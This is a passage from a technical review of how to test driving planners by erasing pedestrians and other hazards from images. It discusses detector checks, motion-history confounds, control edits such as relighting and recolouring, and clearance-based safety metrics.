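A recorded street scene has no matching photograph without the pedestrian, so the usual image-quality scores can't be used to check the removal. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) points out that without such a reference, these scores can measure only how well the edit preserved the background. An edit that left the pedestrian unchanged would therefore get a perfect score.

Yang and colleagues checked the edits with an object detector that is not part of any of the planners. It found the pedestrian in 100 percent of the original images and 8.5 percent of the edited ones, so about one removal in twelve left something that it still detected as the pedestrian. The result on the original images matters because a failure to detect the pedestrian after the edit is weak evidence that the pedestrian is gone if the detector also missed them before.

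The detector counts a pedestrian as found if its confidence is at least 0.5 and its box sufficiently overlaps the annotated one. If the edit leaves behind a pair of legs that scores 0.4, the removal therefore counts as successful. The detector also has no category for shadows or glare. Passing this check shows only that one network no longer detects a person, and the planner may be more sensitive than that network.

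The fill itself may move the plan, which the detector does not measure. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues pasted filled-in patches onto empty road. The patches moved the plan 5 to 17 percent as much as removing a pedestrian did. If a removal moves the plan by 0.30 metres, the fill would account for 1.5 to 5 centimetres of that.

They treat this as an upper limit on the artifact, but it may be too low for difficult images. The space behind a real pedestrian may contain a kerb, a crossing and half a parked car, which are harder to imitate than plain asphalt. An empty road also has no leftover shadow or rim. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the fill causes most of the plan changes in their data.

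Human reviewers can catch things that a detector has no category for. They are reliable on whether the object is gone but much less reliable on whether the rest of the scene is intact. In Vasileva's dashcam study, an audit found the target gone in 81 of 100 clips. Two coders agreed on whether the target was gone in 96 clips, but on whether the rest of the scene was intact in only 71. People are also poor at judging what a network might detect in the grain of the image. Manalu and colleagues have some evidence from the planners themselves, whose new written reasons no longer cited the removed object.

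Testers can drop failed edits. Manalu and colleagues excluded a case if the object was still visible, if remaining evidence identified it, or if the fill had a serious flaw. This makes the remaining edits cleaner, but the excluded scenes are not a random sample. Large, close objects and night scenes with glare are harder to edit, and hazards that are close or hard to see are also more dangerous.

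Excluding failed removals can change a result by more than the number of failures would imply. In Yang and colleagues' main analysis, removing the pedestrian moved the six planners' plans 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as changing the lighting did. For edits that passed the detector, the range was 0.30 to 0.64. Even if the failed removals had no effect, excluding that 8.5 percent of cases would raise the average effect of removal by only about 9 percent. The frames that passed must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps because the pedestrians in them were easier to see. Reporting both figures, as Yang and colleagues do, is safer.

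### What the car's own motion still reveals

Editing the image cannot remove the driver's reaction from the car's recorded motion. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s when the driver sees a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and brakes at 3.2 m/s². One second later, the car is moving at 4.8 m/s and the pedestrian is 5.6 metres away. Given this frame, a planner that simply continues the braking will plan to stop after 3.6 metres, 2 metres short of the pedestrian's position, whether or not the pedestrian is in the image.

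The clearance rule does not exclude this case. Subtracting 1.4 metres for the car and the pedestrian leaves a clearance of 0.6 metres, below the 1-metre limit, so the case counts as needing a reaction. Since the plan doesn't change, the case then counts as a failure to react, even though the planned stop is as good as the human driver's.

The planner's design affects how strongly the recorded motion influences the plan. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) traces the problem in VAD to where ego status enters the network. VAD mixes it into the features it uses to build its top-down view of the scene, which gives the car's motion a short route to the plan. Cercola and colleagues measured the influence in Alpamayo 1.5 on 120 recorded clips. Deleting the motion history changed the planned driving distance about ten times as much as blanking all the cameras did. Some influence is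 reasonable because a plan should depend on speed, but when it is this strong, braking in the motion history could easily hide the effect of removing a pedestrian.

Withholding the ego status is not enough if the planner reads several frames, because the frames still show the car slowing down. People can also notice the camera car's motion. Vasileva showed the edited dashcam clips to an observer who had never seen the originals and asked whether a warning was needed. The observer warned in six of the 81 clips from which the target was gone, four times because of the camera car's own path. In one of those four, the editor had cleanly erased the car ahead, but the camera car still swerved at the end for no visible reason.

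One remedy is to use only frames from before the driver reacted, which the tester can identify from the recorded acceleration. These frames are rare because good drivers react early. In nuScenes, Cercola and colleagues found only a few frames in which the car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. Another remedy is to overwrite the motion inputs, as in the replays at 4 and 8 metres per second, but then any earlier frames contradict the new speed. A simulator avoids both problems because the tester can have the car approach at a steady speed and render matching frames.

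Removing the pedestrian while keeping the recorded motion tests only the effect of the image. Without the pedestrian, the driver would not have braked, and the car would still be travelling at 8 metres per second. The tester can therefore run the planner four times, with and without the pedestrian at both the recorded braking motion and a steady 8 metres per second. Comparing the plans with and without the pedestrian at the same motion gives the effect of the image, and comparing the plans for the same image at different motions gives the effect of the motion history.

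## Control edits that separate the hazard from image change

If removing a pedestrian moves a plan by 0.4 metres, that is little evidence that the planner responded to the pedestrian when a new random seed moves the plan 0.5 metres or a darker image moves it 2 metres. The table lists seven controls for this comparison, starting with the one that changes the input least.

| Control | What the tester changes | Explanation that it can rule out |
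|---|---|---|
| New seed | Nothing in the input | The plan changed by chance |
| Re-encoding | File format, resolution, frame rate | The planner reacts to compression or resizing |
| Identity edit | An editing model redraws the image with the instruction to change nothing | The planner reacts to traces of the editing model |
| Recolouring | The hazard's colour | The planner reacts to repainting in that place |
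| Removing an irrelevant object | An object that has no bearing on the correct plan | The planner reacts when any object disappears |
| Relighting | Brightness and colour of the whole image | Any large visual change moves the plan as much |
| Blanking the cameras | All camera images | The planner doesn't use its cameras |

### The noise floor

Repeated runs on the unedited frame measure the noise floor, which is zero for a planner with no random step. They also allow a test on a single frame. The tester makes a reference plan from the original image, then 19 more plans from the same image with new seeds, and one from the edited image with another new seed. If the hazard has no effect, each of the 20 later plans is equally likely to lie farthest from the reference, so the plan from the edited image has a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest. Over 200 frames, chance alone would produce about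 ten such results, so the tester should check how far the count exceeds ten.

Subtracting the noise floor from the measured displacement underestimates the pedestrian's effect, because the squares of independent shifts roughly add, rather than the shifts themselves. If the pedestrian shifts the plan by 0.3 metres and random variation shifts it by 0.4 metres in an unrelated direction, the total displacement is about √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 metres. Subtracting 0.4 leaves 0.1 metres, a third of the pedestrian's effect.

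Manalu and colleagues reduce the random variation beforehand by comparing plans only within the same scene and seed, and repeat everything with three seeds.

### Object removals without a noise floor

The study of Alpamayo 1 by Panda and colleagues shows how hard results are to read without this control. Their removals from 210 nuScenes frames produced 3,062 edited images. Because Alpamayo 1 generates its plans partly at random, they sampled *K* plans for each image, averaged them, and compared the averages:

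mean plan at time *t*: p̄(t) = (1/K) · Σ pₖ(t)

average deviation = (1/T) · Σ |p̄_edited(t) − p̄_original(t)|

The first sum runs over the *K* sampled plans and the second over the *T* future positions. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of about √K. If two single plans typically lie 0.7 metres apart, as Theodoridis and colleagues found for the later Alpamayo models, the averages of six plans would still lie about 0.29 metres apart. Averaging can also hide a real change. If all the plans for one image go straight, while half the plans for the other image swerve left and half swerve right, the two mean plans can be the same.

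The average deviation was 0.66 metres for buses, 0.46 for people, 0.35 for cars and 0.28 for umbrellas. For fire hydrants it was 0.54 metres, more than for people, but there were only 17 hydrants. A few large values dominate these averages. A quarter of the people moved the plan by less than 0.06 metres, while the most influential one moved it by 5.28 metres.

Panda and colleagues do not report how far the mean plan moves when the unedited image is run with a different seed, but their influence rankings across three seeds give an indirect indication. Across those runs, 39.7 percent of the top-three objects stayed in the top three, and only 5.7 percent of all objects kept their exact rank. If the ranks were shuffled at random in a scene with 15 objects, about the average here, those figures would be 4 percent and 0.4 percent. The rankings therefore contain some information about the objects,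 but a single run does not reliably show which object mattered.

Several of their other findings are close to what noise would produce. Removing an object brought the best of the sampled plans closer to the human driver's path in 49.3 percent of cases. Chance would give 50 percent, but they take the result as a sign that the planner uses the image as a whole. In the average scene, the most influential object lay 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 15 random draws from an exponential distribution, which is similarly skewed, would lie about 2.3 above it. If the noise is this large, chance is enough to explain the odd cases they describe, such as a tennis racket that ranked first in its scene.

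The traffic-light result looks more like a real effect. Among the 119 lights with an identifiable colour, removing a red one moved the plan 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. But the noise floor may also be higher at red lights, for example if the car stays still in some of the planner's random draws and pulls away in others. A tester should measure the noise floor separately for each frame, because an average over all frames would miss such differences.

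All these figures come from a planner given only one still image from the front camera, and the noise floor could be higher here than in normal driving. In their layer-by-layer analysis, Panda and colleagues also found that the last part of the planner greatly magnifies small internal differences, so it would magnify accidental ones too.

A noise floor is only valid for displacements measured over the same plan duration. If one plan is 0.2 metres per second faster than another, the average distance between them is 0.25 metres over 2.5 seconds but 0.64 metres over 6.4 seconds.

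### Re-encoding, redrawing and recolouring

Even with no random variation, removing a hazard from a video changes more than the hazard. Saving the edited video can alter its format and resolution, and the editing model may redraw parts of the picture that should stay the same. Vasileva separated these effects using five versions of each of 207 dashcam clips. The six general-purpose multimodal models in this study issue warnings rather than plan paths, but the same controls would work for a planner that reads video.

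The first version is the original clip, and the second is the same clip converted to the video editor's format. The third is the editor's output when instructed to change nothing. In the fourth, the editor changed the colour of the road user that caused the accident, and in the fifth it removed that road user.

Recolouring matches removal most closely in how much of the image it changes. Within the box around the road user, recolouring visibly changed 45 percent of the pixels in the typical clip, compared with 44 percent for removal and 11 percent for the instruction to change nothing. Outside the box, all three changed 6 or 7 percent. The recoloured and removed versions therefore differ mainly in whether the road user is there.

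Each model received the five seconds of video that ended half a second before the accident. The table gives the range of results across the six models.

| Comparison | Change in warning rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Re-encoded, compared with original | −1.9 to +5.8 |
| Told to change nothing, compared with re-encoded | −3.9 to +1.9 |
| Recoloured, compared with re-encoded | −2.9 to +1.0 |
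| Removed, compared with recoloured | −62.3 to −16.4 |

Removal had a clear effect on all six models, while none of the control shifts was distinguishable from zero for any of them. The table shows no increase in warnings after recolouring, although the editor turned most of the road users bright yellow, which could have made them easier to notice. Such an increase would have made removal look more effective than it was. Recolouring doesn't suit hazards whose meaning depends on their colour, such as traffic lights and fire engines.

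The small control shifts are net changes, so they can hide differences on individual clips, where a warning lost on one cancels a warning gained on another. Vasileva also showed 801 video segments to each model twice. Agreement between the two answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Displacement between plans is never negative, so displacements on different clips can't cancel. A planner with random variation will show some displacement even after a harmless edit, so the tester has to compare the displacement from the control edit with the displacement from the removal instead of expecting the control to produce none.

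The timing of the effect is further evidence that the hazard causes it. Removing the road user lowered the warning rate by 3.8 to 18.5 points one second before the hazard developed, and by 12.1 to 47.3 points half a second after. If the models were reacting to traces of the editing, the drop should have been about the same in the early segments, which were also edited. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the road user is often farther away and smaller in the early segments, so the editor has less to repaint.

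#### Failed removals as a control

The 19 failed removals in the audit of 100 edited clips provide another comparison. The editor had processed these clips, but the road user was still visible or something else had taken its place. If editing itself suppressed warnings, it should have done so here too. For the 81 successful removals, warnings dropped by between 17.3 and 76.5 points, depending on the model. For the 19 failures, the change ranged from a drop of 10.5 points to a rise of 15.8, and no model's change was distinguishable from zero.

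With only nineteen clips, the uncertainty is wide. For the least responsive model, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL, the drop was 10.5 points when removal failed and 17.3 when it succeeded, a difference too small to show much about that model. The comparison is convincing for GPT-6 Astra, which had a drop of 76.5 points when removal succeeded and a rise of 5.3 when it failed.

In 33 of the 81 successful removals, the editor also altered something else, usually by deleting other road users. Those extra deletions could have lowered the number of warnings. But in the 48 clips where the rest of the scene was intact, the drop in warnings was slightly larger for every model, at 20.8 to 77.1 points.

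#### Applying these controls to planners

Frame timing needs more care for a planner than for a warning system, because a planner may estimate motion from successive images. The editor in the dashcam study converted footage from 30 frames per second to 24, and its output drifted slightly. Vasileva therefore paired each edited frame with the original frame whose background matched best, and 97.7 percent of the pairs were within one original frame of each other. At 8 metres per second, an error of one original frame shifts the car by 27 centimetres.

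A separate re-encoding control is less necessary if the original images go through exactly the same processing as the edited ones. Manalu and colleagues kept the camera order, timestamps, resizing, driving instructions and motion inputs identical for both versions. This does not control for traces of the fill-in model, which only the edited images contain. Yang and colleagues addressed those traces by pasting patches onto empty road, but not where the pedestrian stood. Recolouring the pedestrian's coat would test the effect of an edit at that location.

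The same approach works for text. Manalu and colleagues altered a planner's written reasons and compared each edit that changed the meaning with a paraphrase that kept it, which is the textual equivalent of recolouring. They also fed the unaltered reasons back through the same procedure to check that it worked.

### Removing an irrelevant object

Recolouring the hazard does not remove it, so this control cannot rule out that the planner changes its plan whenever any object disappears. To test this, the tester removes an object that should not affect the correct plan, such as a car parked on the far side of the road.

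Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Causal Agents* on an earlier type of model, the motion forecaster, which predicts where a car will go from a map and the recorded tracks of the road users around it. The forecaster uses no images, so deleting a road user leaves no repainted area.

Five people reviewed each scene and marked every road user that would influence a human driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it. This rule is the safer choice because wrongly marking a harmless car only shrinks the control group, while missing a hazard would put that hazard in the control group. On average, 13 percent of the road users in a scene were relevant.

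The researchers then deleted different groups and measured how much the prediction error changed in either direction. The error is the distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six predicted paths.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error (metres) |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are relevant ones | 0.051 |

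When the researchers deleted all the irrelevant road users, the error changed by 25 to 38 percent, depending on the model. In metres, this was nearly as large as the change from deleting all the relevant ones, but the irrelevant group was several times larger. When the researchers deleted equal numbers from each group, the relevant road users had almost three times the effect. Without this second comparison, the models would have seemed to barely distinguish between the two groups.

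Even with equal numbers, the groups are not fully comparable, because the relevant road users were closer: 28 metres away on average, compared with 49 metres for all road users. The models were usually less sensitive to deletions farther away, so distance may account for some of the threefold difference.

The measure doesn't detect some changes in the prediction. If the predicted path moves from 1 metre left of the human's path to 1 metre right of it, the error stays the same. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the areas that the predicted paths covered before and after the deletion, and found a similar result.

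They suggest several reasons why irrelevant road users affect these models' predictions. Streets with almost no traffic may be rare in the training data, so deleting most of the traffic creates an unfamiliar scene. Models may also have learned accidental correlations with details such as the number of cars in a distant car park. And some predictions violated traffic rules after the deletion, as if the model had been using the other cars to infer where it could drive.

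That last explanation matters for planners that use cameras. The forecasters received a detailed map, so they didn't need to infer the road from parked cars. A planner without a map may reasonably use a row of parked cars to locate the kerb. Removing one of those cars doesn't change the correct plan, but it removes information that helps the planner find that plan. A small shift in the plan after such an edit is therefore not always a fault.

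#### Removing objects inside the planner

In *CADET*, Guo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, but they intervened after the planner had detected the road users instead of editing the image. SparseDrive represents each detected road user as a list of numbers, called a query, which it passes to its planning stage. Guo and colleagues set one query at a time to zero and reran the planning stage.

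Across 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 road users, removing a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan by a relative amount of 0.046 on average. Removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005, about a ninth as much. This is good evidence that SparseDrive responds to more than the loss of an object. However, the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as the average relevant one.

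This second comparison compares a maximum with an average. There were roughly 40 irrelevant road users per frame, and the largest of 40 values will be well above their mean. If the values followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest would be about 0.021. The measured 0.048 is more than twice that, so a few irrelevant road users seem to have an unusually strong influence, though comparing the maximum with the mean exaggerates it.

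Editing queries avoids fill-in artifacts, but a query of zeros may be as unlike the planning stage's training inputs as a black rectangle is unlike a camera planner's. It also tests only the planning stage. The pedestrian's pixels remain in the image, so information about the pedestrian may still reach the plan by another route. The method also requires a planner with separate queries for each object.

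Guo and colleagues tested whether their audit could find known faults by building 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two planted shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards in sunny weather. Flagging every object with a large influence on the plan found 92 percent of the planted cases, but only 34 percent of the flagged objects were irrelevant, because real hazards also have a large influence. Flagging only influential objects that could not physically affect the car found 89 percent of the planted cases, and 95 percent of the flags were correct. An audit must therefore determine an object's relevance independently of the planner's response. The planner was a toy, so these percentages may not carry over to released planners.

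#### Matching the object

The irrelevant object removed as a control should be similar to the hazard in size and distance. In the nuScenes study by Panda and colleagues, the most influential object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second covered 13,932, and objects ranked below fifth covered fewer than 5,000. Large objects are often close and therefore important, but removing them also repaints more of the image. If the tester removes a nearby pedestrian and uses the removal of a distant sign as the control, removing the pedestrian will probably have the larger effect even if the planner reacts only to the repainting. An adult standing on the pavement at the same distance as the pedestrian is a better control.

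The choice of control object should also not depend on the planner's plans. If the tester picks the object whose edit changed the plan least, the control's effect will look small because of how the object was chosen.

### Relighting the scene

Yang and colleagues use a control that changes nearly every pixel and leaves every object in place. They darken the image so that it resembles night:

darkened image = clip( g · sat(f)^γ · τ + σ · ε )

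Here *f* is the original image, with brightness values from 0 to 1. The function sat reduces the colour saturation to 45 percent. The exponent γ = 2.2 and the factor g = 0.45 darken the image, and τ adds a blue tint. The last term adds grain, where ε is random noise and σ = 7/255. The grain for each frame is fixed. The function clip keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Ignoring the tint, a white pixel drops from 1 to 0.45 and a mid-grey one from 0.5 to about 0.10. Dark areas lose most of their contrast. For example, if a pedestrian in dark clothes (brightness 0.2) stands in front of asphalt (brightness 0.3), their difference in brightness shrinks from about 26 steps to 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is less than the grain in a single pixel. The pedestrian's shape is still visible because it covers many pixels, but it is much fainter.

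The detector that checked the removals still found the pedestrian in 89.9 percent of the darkened images. In about one image in ten, the darkening may therefore have acted partly as a removal. The darkened images are also not realistic night scenes, since they have no headlights, street lamps or glare.

The movement of the plan under this edit is what Yang and colleagues call the interference displacement, *I*. They compare it with *F*, the displacement caused by removing the pedestrian:

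I = average distance between the original plan and the plan for the darkened image

F = average distance between the original plan and the blind plan

ratio = (mean of F) / (mean of I)

Both distances are averages over the 2.5 seconds of the plan. The ratio is well above 1 if a planner uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, but it was well below 1 for all six planners. The table also shows how the darkening changed the plan's speed and average clearance from the pedestrian. LTF is a camera-based planner, and SimLingo is built on a vision-language model and trained in the CARLA simulator.

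| Planner | Ratio (95% interval) | Planned speed in the dark | Clearance in the dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 (0.17–0.30) | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | 0.23 (0.19–0.28) | +12% | −0.24 m |
| SimLingo | 0.23 (0.18–0.29) | +16% | −0.47 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 (0.16–0.35) | −2% | +0.03 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 (0.33–0.55) | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 (0.37–0.58) | −8% | +0.15 m |

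The ratios also stay below 1 for the removals that passed the detector check.

#### Whether darkness is a fair yardstick

A ratio of 1 is not a natural boundary between good and bad planners, because the ratio depends on how strong the darkening is. Yang and colleagues report one setting. With a milder exponent and less grain, *I* would probably shrink and the ratio would rise, perhaps above 1, even if the planner treated pedestrians the same way. Darkening also changes the whole image, while removal changes a small part of it. The motion forecasters reacted more strongly when more irrelevant road users disappeared, and a planner may likewise react more when more pixels change.

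If the correct plan is the same before and after a change of light, a planner shouldn't move its plan four times as far for that change as for the removal of a pedestrian in or beside its path, however large the change of light is. Doing so shows that the planner is unsteady, but not that it ignores pedestrians. For example, a planner might shorten its plan by 3 metres when it sees a pedestrian and by 4 metres when the image gets darker. Its ratio of pedestrian response to lighting response is 0.75, but its response to the pedestrian may be exactly right.

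Yang and colleagues treat the control's effect, *I*, as an upper bound on how far the plan moves for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian. If removing the pedestrian moves the plan farther than this, image change is an unlikely explanation. If it moves the plan less, image change could still explain the result, and a smaller, matched control such as recolouring would be a better comparison.

The choice of scenes also affects the result. In the 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, removal moved the plan more than darkening did in only 4 to 23 percent of cases. The car was stationary in most of those scenes, so *F* should usually have been close to zero. In such scenes, a low ratio is some evidence of how the planner responds to lighting but almost none of how it responds to pedestrians.

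Yang and colleagues made no darkened plans for the replays at 4 and 8 metres per second, so they could not apply their usual requirement that *F* exceed *I* for avoidance to count as genuine. Omitting this requirement can only increase the number of cases that pass, so it doesn't explain why they found so few.

Darkening the image may move the plan more than a pedestrian does only because it is a larger edit. A tester could check this by darkening the image in several steps and plotting how far the plan moves at each one. If a barely visible change in light already moves the plan more than a pedestrian does, the size of the edit can't be the reason.

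#### Whether darkness justifies a different plan

Relighting is a valid control only if the correct plan stays the same. People often drive more slowly at night because they can't see as far, so slowing down in the dark may be correct for a planner too. *I* would then include a justified response, and the ratio would be too low.

Caution could explain some of the result for DiffusionDriveV2, which planned to drive 8 percent slower and kept more distance from the pedestrian. It is also the only one of the six planners that reads LiDAR, which the darkening left unchanged. But caution can't explain the results for DiffusionDrive, LTF and SimLingo, which planned to drive 12 to 37 percent faster in the dark and passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian.

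Losing sight of the pedestrian probably wasn't the main reason these three planners chose faster plans, because deleting the pedestrian moved their plans less than a quarter as far as darkening the image did. Darkness also hides everything else, including parked cars and vehicles ahead, and a planner that detects fewer obstacles may plan a longer path. The planners may also have learned to associate darkness with speed by imitating recorded night drives, if those took place in lighter traffic. The darkened images alone can't show which of these two explanations is right, but neither would justify the faster plan.

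Darkening moved AutoVLA's and Alpamayo 1.5's plans at least twice as far as removing the pedestrian did, but barely changed their average speed. The plans must therefore have become faster in some scenes and slower in others, or moved sideways. A general rule such as "slow down at night" would not produce this pattern.

### Blanking the cameras

Blanking every camera shows how much the plan depends on the images at all. It is not strictly a control edit, because a car that suddenly loses its camera input should change its plan. If blanking moves the plan no farther than a new seed does, the planner isn't using its cameras in that frame, and there is no point in removing a pedestrian from the image.

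Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras of four planners. The average shift in the plan ranged from 2.37 metres for AutoVLA to 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. They express the effects of other edits on each planner as percentages of that planner's average. A shift of 0.3 metres is therefore 13 percent for AutoVLA and 9 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The average also depends somewhat on the scenes, since AutoVLA's rose to 2.58 metres on a second dataset.

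A large figure on this scale doesn't mean that the images are the main influence on the plan. Cercola and colleagues found that the motion history has a much stronger influence in Alpamayo 1.5. A response can also be adequate when the percentage is small. For a pedestrian at the edge of the lane, moving half a metre to the side may be enough, and that would be only 15 percent for Alpamayo 1.5.

The scale may also be too long, because part of the movement may be a reaction to the unfamiliar blank images and not to the loss of information about the road. This would then make every other edit look small by comparison. A tester could get a more meaningful upper reference by removing all the road users and leaving the street as it is, but this would require repainting much more of the image.

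## Measuring whether the plan became safer or only moved

Control edits help show whether the hazard changed the plan, but the new plan could move towards a pedestrian or away from one. The tester therefore has to measure the direction of the change as well as its size.

### How far the plan moved

The displacement *F* from the relighting comparison measures the size of the change. Yang and colleagues calculate it from the original plan and the blind plan at 26 moments, every tenth of a second from 0 to 2.5 seconds:

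F = (1/26) · Σ |X(t) − B(t)|

X(t) is the car's position at time *t* in the original plan, and B(t) is its position in the blind plan.

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 8 metres per second with a pedestrian standing in its lane 12 metres ahead. Its blind plan holds that speed and covers 20 metres. With the pedestrian in view, the planner might set a steady speed of 6.8 metres per second and cover 17 metres, or 9.2 metres per second and cover 23. It might also keep its forward speed and drift steadily to one side, ending 3 metres from its original line. *F* is 1.5 metres in all three cases, but the slower plan hits the pedestrian a little later, the faster one hits them sooner and harder, and the drifting one passes them with about 0.4 metres to spare.

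Manalu and colleagues also report the distance between the final positions of the two plans, but it is 3 metres in all three cases. They warn that a larger distance does not make a plan better, worse or less safe.

Real planners show the same lack of connection. Panda and colleagues studied 360 object removals that each moved Alpamayo 1's plan by more than about half a metre. The size of the shift was unrelated to whether the plan ended up closer to the human driver's path or farther from it (rank correlation +0.03). Random variation in the plans may partly explain the lack of correlation, and closeness to the human's path isn't a measure of safety. But *ExceptionDrive*, which measures clearance, found that when a hazard appeared, AutoVLA's plans moved farther than those of ST-P3, another camera-based planner (1.97 metres against 1.57). Yet AutoVLA's score for keeping the required distance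 was half of ST-P3's.

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, count an object as relevant if it displaces the plan at all. That works for Autoware, the conventional driving software they tested, because they gave its planning stage exact object positions instead of images. In one scene, a car approaching an intersection makes the ego vehicle plan to slow down, and the displacement is 6.1 metres over a 5-second plan. When the other car stops and yields instead, the two plans are identical. With a camera-based planner, a threshold of zero would count almost every object as relevant, because the repainted background alone can shift the plan by a few centimetres.

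A displacement of zero doesn't prove an object irrelevant either, because something else may require the same plan, as with the pedestrian at the red light. Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from an empty road and adding one object at a time. But this method can miss objects that matter only in combination. A van in the next lane may have no effect on an otherwise empty road, but it can prevent the car from steering around a pedestrian.

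### Four readings of clearance

To find out whether a change made the plan safer, Yang and colleagues calculate the clearance c(t) for both plans. Clearance is the distance between the car and the pedestrian's recorded position, minus 1.4 metres to account for the size of the two, as in the rule for selecting scenes. Yang and colleagues summarise each plan's clearance in four ways.

| Reading | Calculation | What a difference between the plans shows |
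|---|---|---|
| Mean clearance, *S* | Average of c(t), with values above 10 metres counted as 10 | The car is farther away on average |
| No contact, *A* | 1 if c(t) stays above 0, otherwise 0 | Seeing the pedestrian prevents or causes a collision |
| Closest approach, *C* | Smallest c(t) in metres, limited to between 0 and 1 | The car leaves more room at the nearest point |
| Time to proximity, *T* | Time until c(t) falls below 1 metre, divided by 2.5 seconds; 1 if it never does | The car gets close later or not at all |

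The 10-metre cap prevents distant pedestrians from dominating the average. *C* stops rising at 1 metre, which the researchers treat as the edge of personal space.

They then subtract each reading for the blind plan from the same reading for the original plan and combine the differences (written Δ) into a score called hazard sensitivity:

HS = ¼ · [ΔA + ΔC + ΔT + tanh(ΔS / 1 m)]

Tanh maps the difference in mean clearance to a value between −1 and 1. A gain of 0.5 metres becomes 0.46, and a gain of 3 metres becomes 0.995. HS therefore has the same range, and a positive value is supposed to mean that seeing the pedestrian made the plan safer. The researchers calculate HS only for cases that need a reaction, and leave out cars moving at less than 1 metre per second.

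They set 0.15 as the lowest acceptable score. For comparison, they replaced the original plan with the human driver's recorded path and got 0.57. The human's path and the planner's blind plan also differ for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, so 0.57 isn't an upper limit. If a planner generally drives faster than people do, for example, the human will look more responsive next to its blind plans.

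The highest possible score also varies from case to case. Suppose the blind plan comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian after 1.4 seconds and passes with a clearance of 0.8 metres. There was no collision to prevent, so ΔA can't be positive. ΔC can be at most 0.2 and ΔT at most 0.44, so even a perfect response scores less than 0.41. A planner whose blind plans mostly hit the pedestrian can therefore score higher than one whose blind plans mostly pass close by.

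Yang and colleagues describe the four readings as standard measures from traffic engineering and cite Gettman and Head's *Surrogate Safety Measures from Traffic Simulation Models* (2003), which recommends five measures for judging near-collisions between simulated vehicles. Three measure how severe the conflict is: time to collision, deceleration rate, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it. The other two, maximum speed and the difference in speed, measure how severe a collision would be.

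Time to proximity is close to the first of these, but mean clearance is not among the five. None of the four readings measures the severity of a collision. Yang and colleagues deliberately left speed out because the same deceleration can be safe or unsafe depending on where the person is. That is a good reason not to reward braking itself, but it doesn't apply to impact speed, which already depends on where the person is.

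### Specificity, scaling and exposure

To detect planners that brake for every person they see, Yang and colleagues calculate specificity for the cases that need no reaction:

SP = exp(−F / 0.5 m)

Specificity is 1 if the plan doesn't move. It falls to 0.82 for a shift of 0.1 metres, 0.37 for 0.5 metres and 0.14 for 1 metre. The researchers accept values of 0.8 or more, which allows a shift of up to about 11 centimetres.

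If the tester averages this score over cases, rare large movements lower the average less than frequent small ones. A planner that shifts by half a metre in every case scores 0.37, while one that shifts by a metre in half the cases and not at all in the rest scores 0.57, although the average shift is the same. Random variation between runs also lowers the score. If a new seed moves the plan by 0.7 metres, as Theodoridis and colleagues found for two Alpamayo models, a planner that does not respond to pedestrians would score only about 0.25 unless both runs use the same seed.

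Specificity does not distinguish changes that make the plan safer from changes that make it more dangerous. Slowing slightly for a child at the kerb lowers the score as much as drifting towards the child, so a low score can reflect reasonable caution as well as unsteadiness.

Scaling measures whether a planner responds more when the danger is greater. It is the rank correlation between hazard sensitivity and required deceleration across the cases that need a reaction. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so a planner whose score rises only from 0.01 in mild cases to 0.02 in severe ones can have a perfect correlation of 1. A planner that always leaves plenty of space may have a correlation near zero because it has little to improve. The human paths had a correlation of 0.13, so Yang and colleagues regard this measure as informative mainly for planners with low hazard sensitivity.

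The last measure, exposure, is meant to identify planners that avoid pedestrians only because they never plan to go far. It is the length of the original plan divided by the distance the human driver covered in the same time. The researchers take the median over all frames in which the human covered at least half a metre, and accept values from 0.8 to 1.2.

Exposure partly depends on the response to pedestrians, because the human driver's reaction to them affects how far the human drives. If the driver stopped after 8 metres and the planner continues for 20, the exposure is 2.5, even if both would have driven the same distance on an empty road. The cleanest comparison would use the blind plans on frames where no pedestrian affected the human driver.

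A deterministic planner that ignores pedestrians would produce the same plan before and after a clean removal. Its displacement and hazard sensitivity would be 0, and its specificity would be a perfect 1. It would have no scaling value, because a correlation can't be computed from scores that don't vary, and its exposure could be anything, including 1. Specificity and exposure together could therefore make a planner that would run people over look good, so a tester has to read them alongside hazard sensitivity.

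### A three-part rule for avoidance

Hazard sensitivity is an average, and a tester may also want to count the individual cases in which the planner avoided the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues count a case as genuine avoidance if it meets three conditions:

1. The plan moved: F ≥ 0.5 m.
2. The movement gained distance: ΔS ≥ 0.5 m.
3. The pedestrian mattered more than the lighting: F > I, where *I* is the displacement caused by darkening the image.

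The first condition is redundant because any case that meets the second also meets the first. Moving the car by some distance at a given moment can change its clearance by at most that distance, so the average gain in clearance cannot exceed *F*. The threshold on *F* is still useful for counting cases in which the plan moved without gaining clearance.

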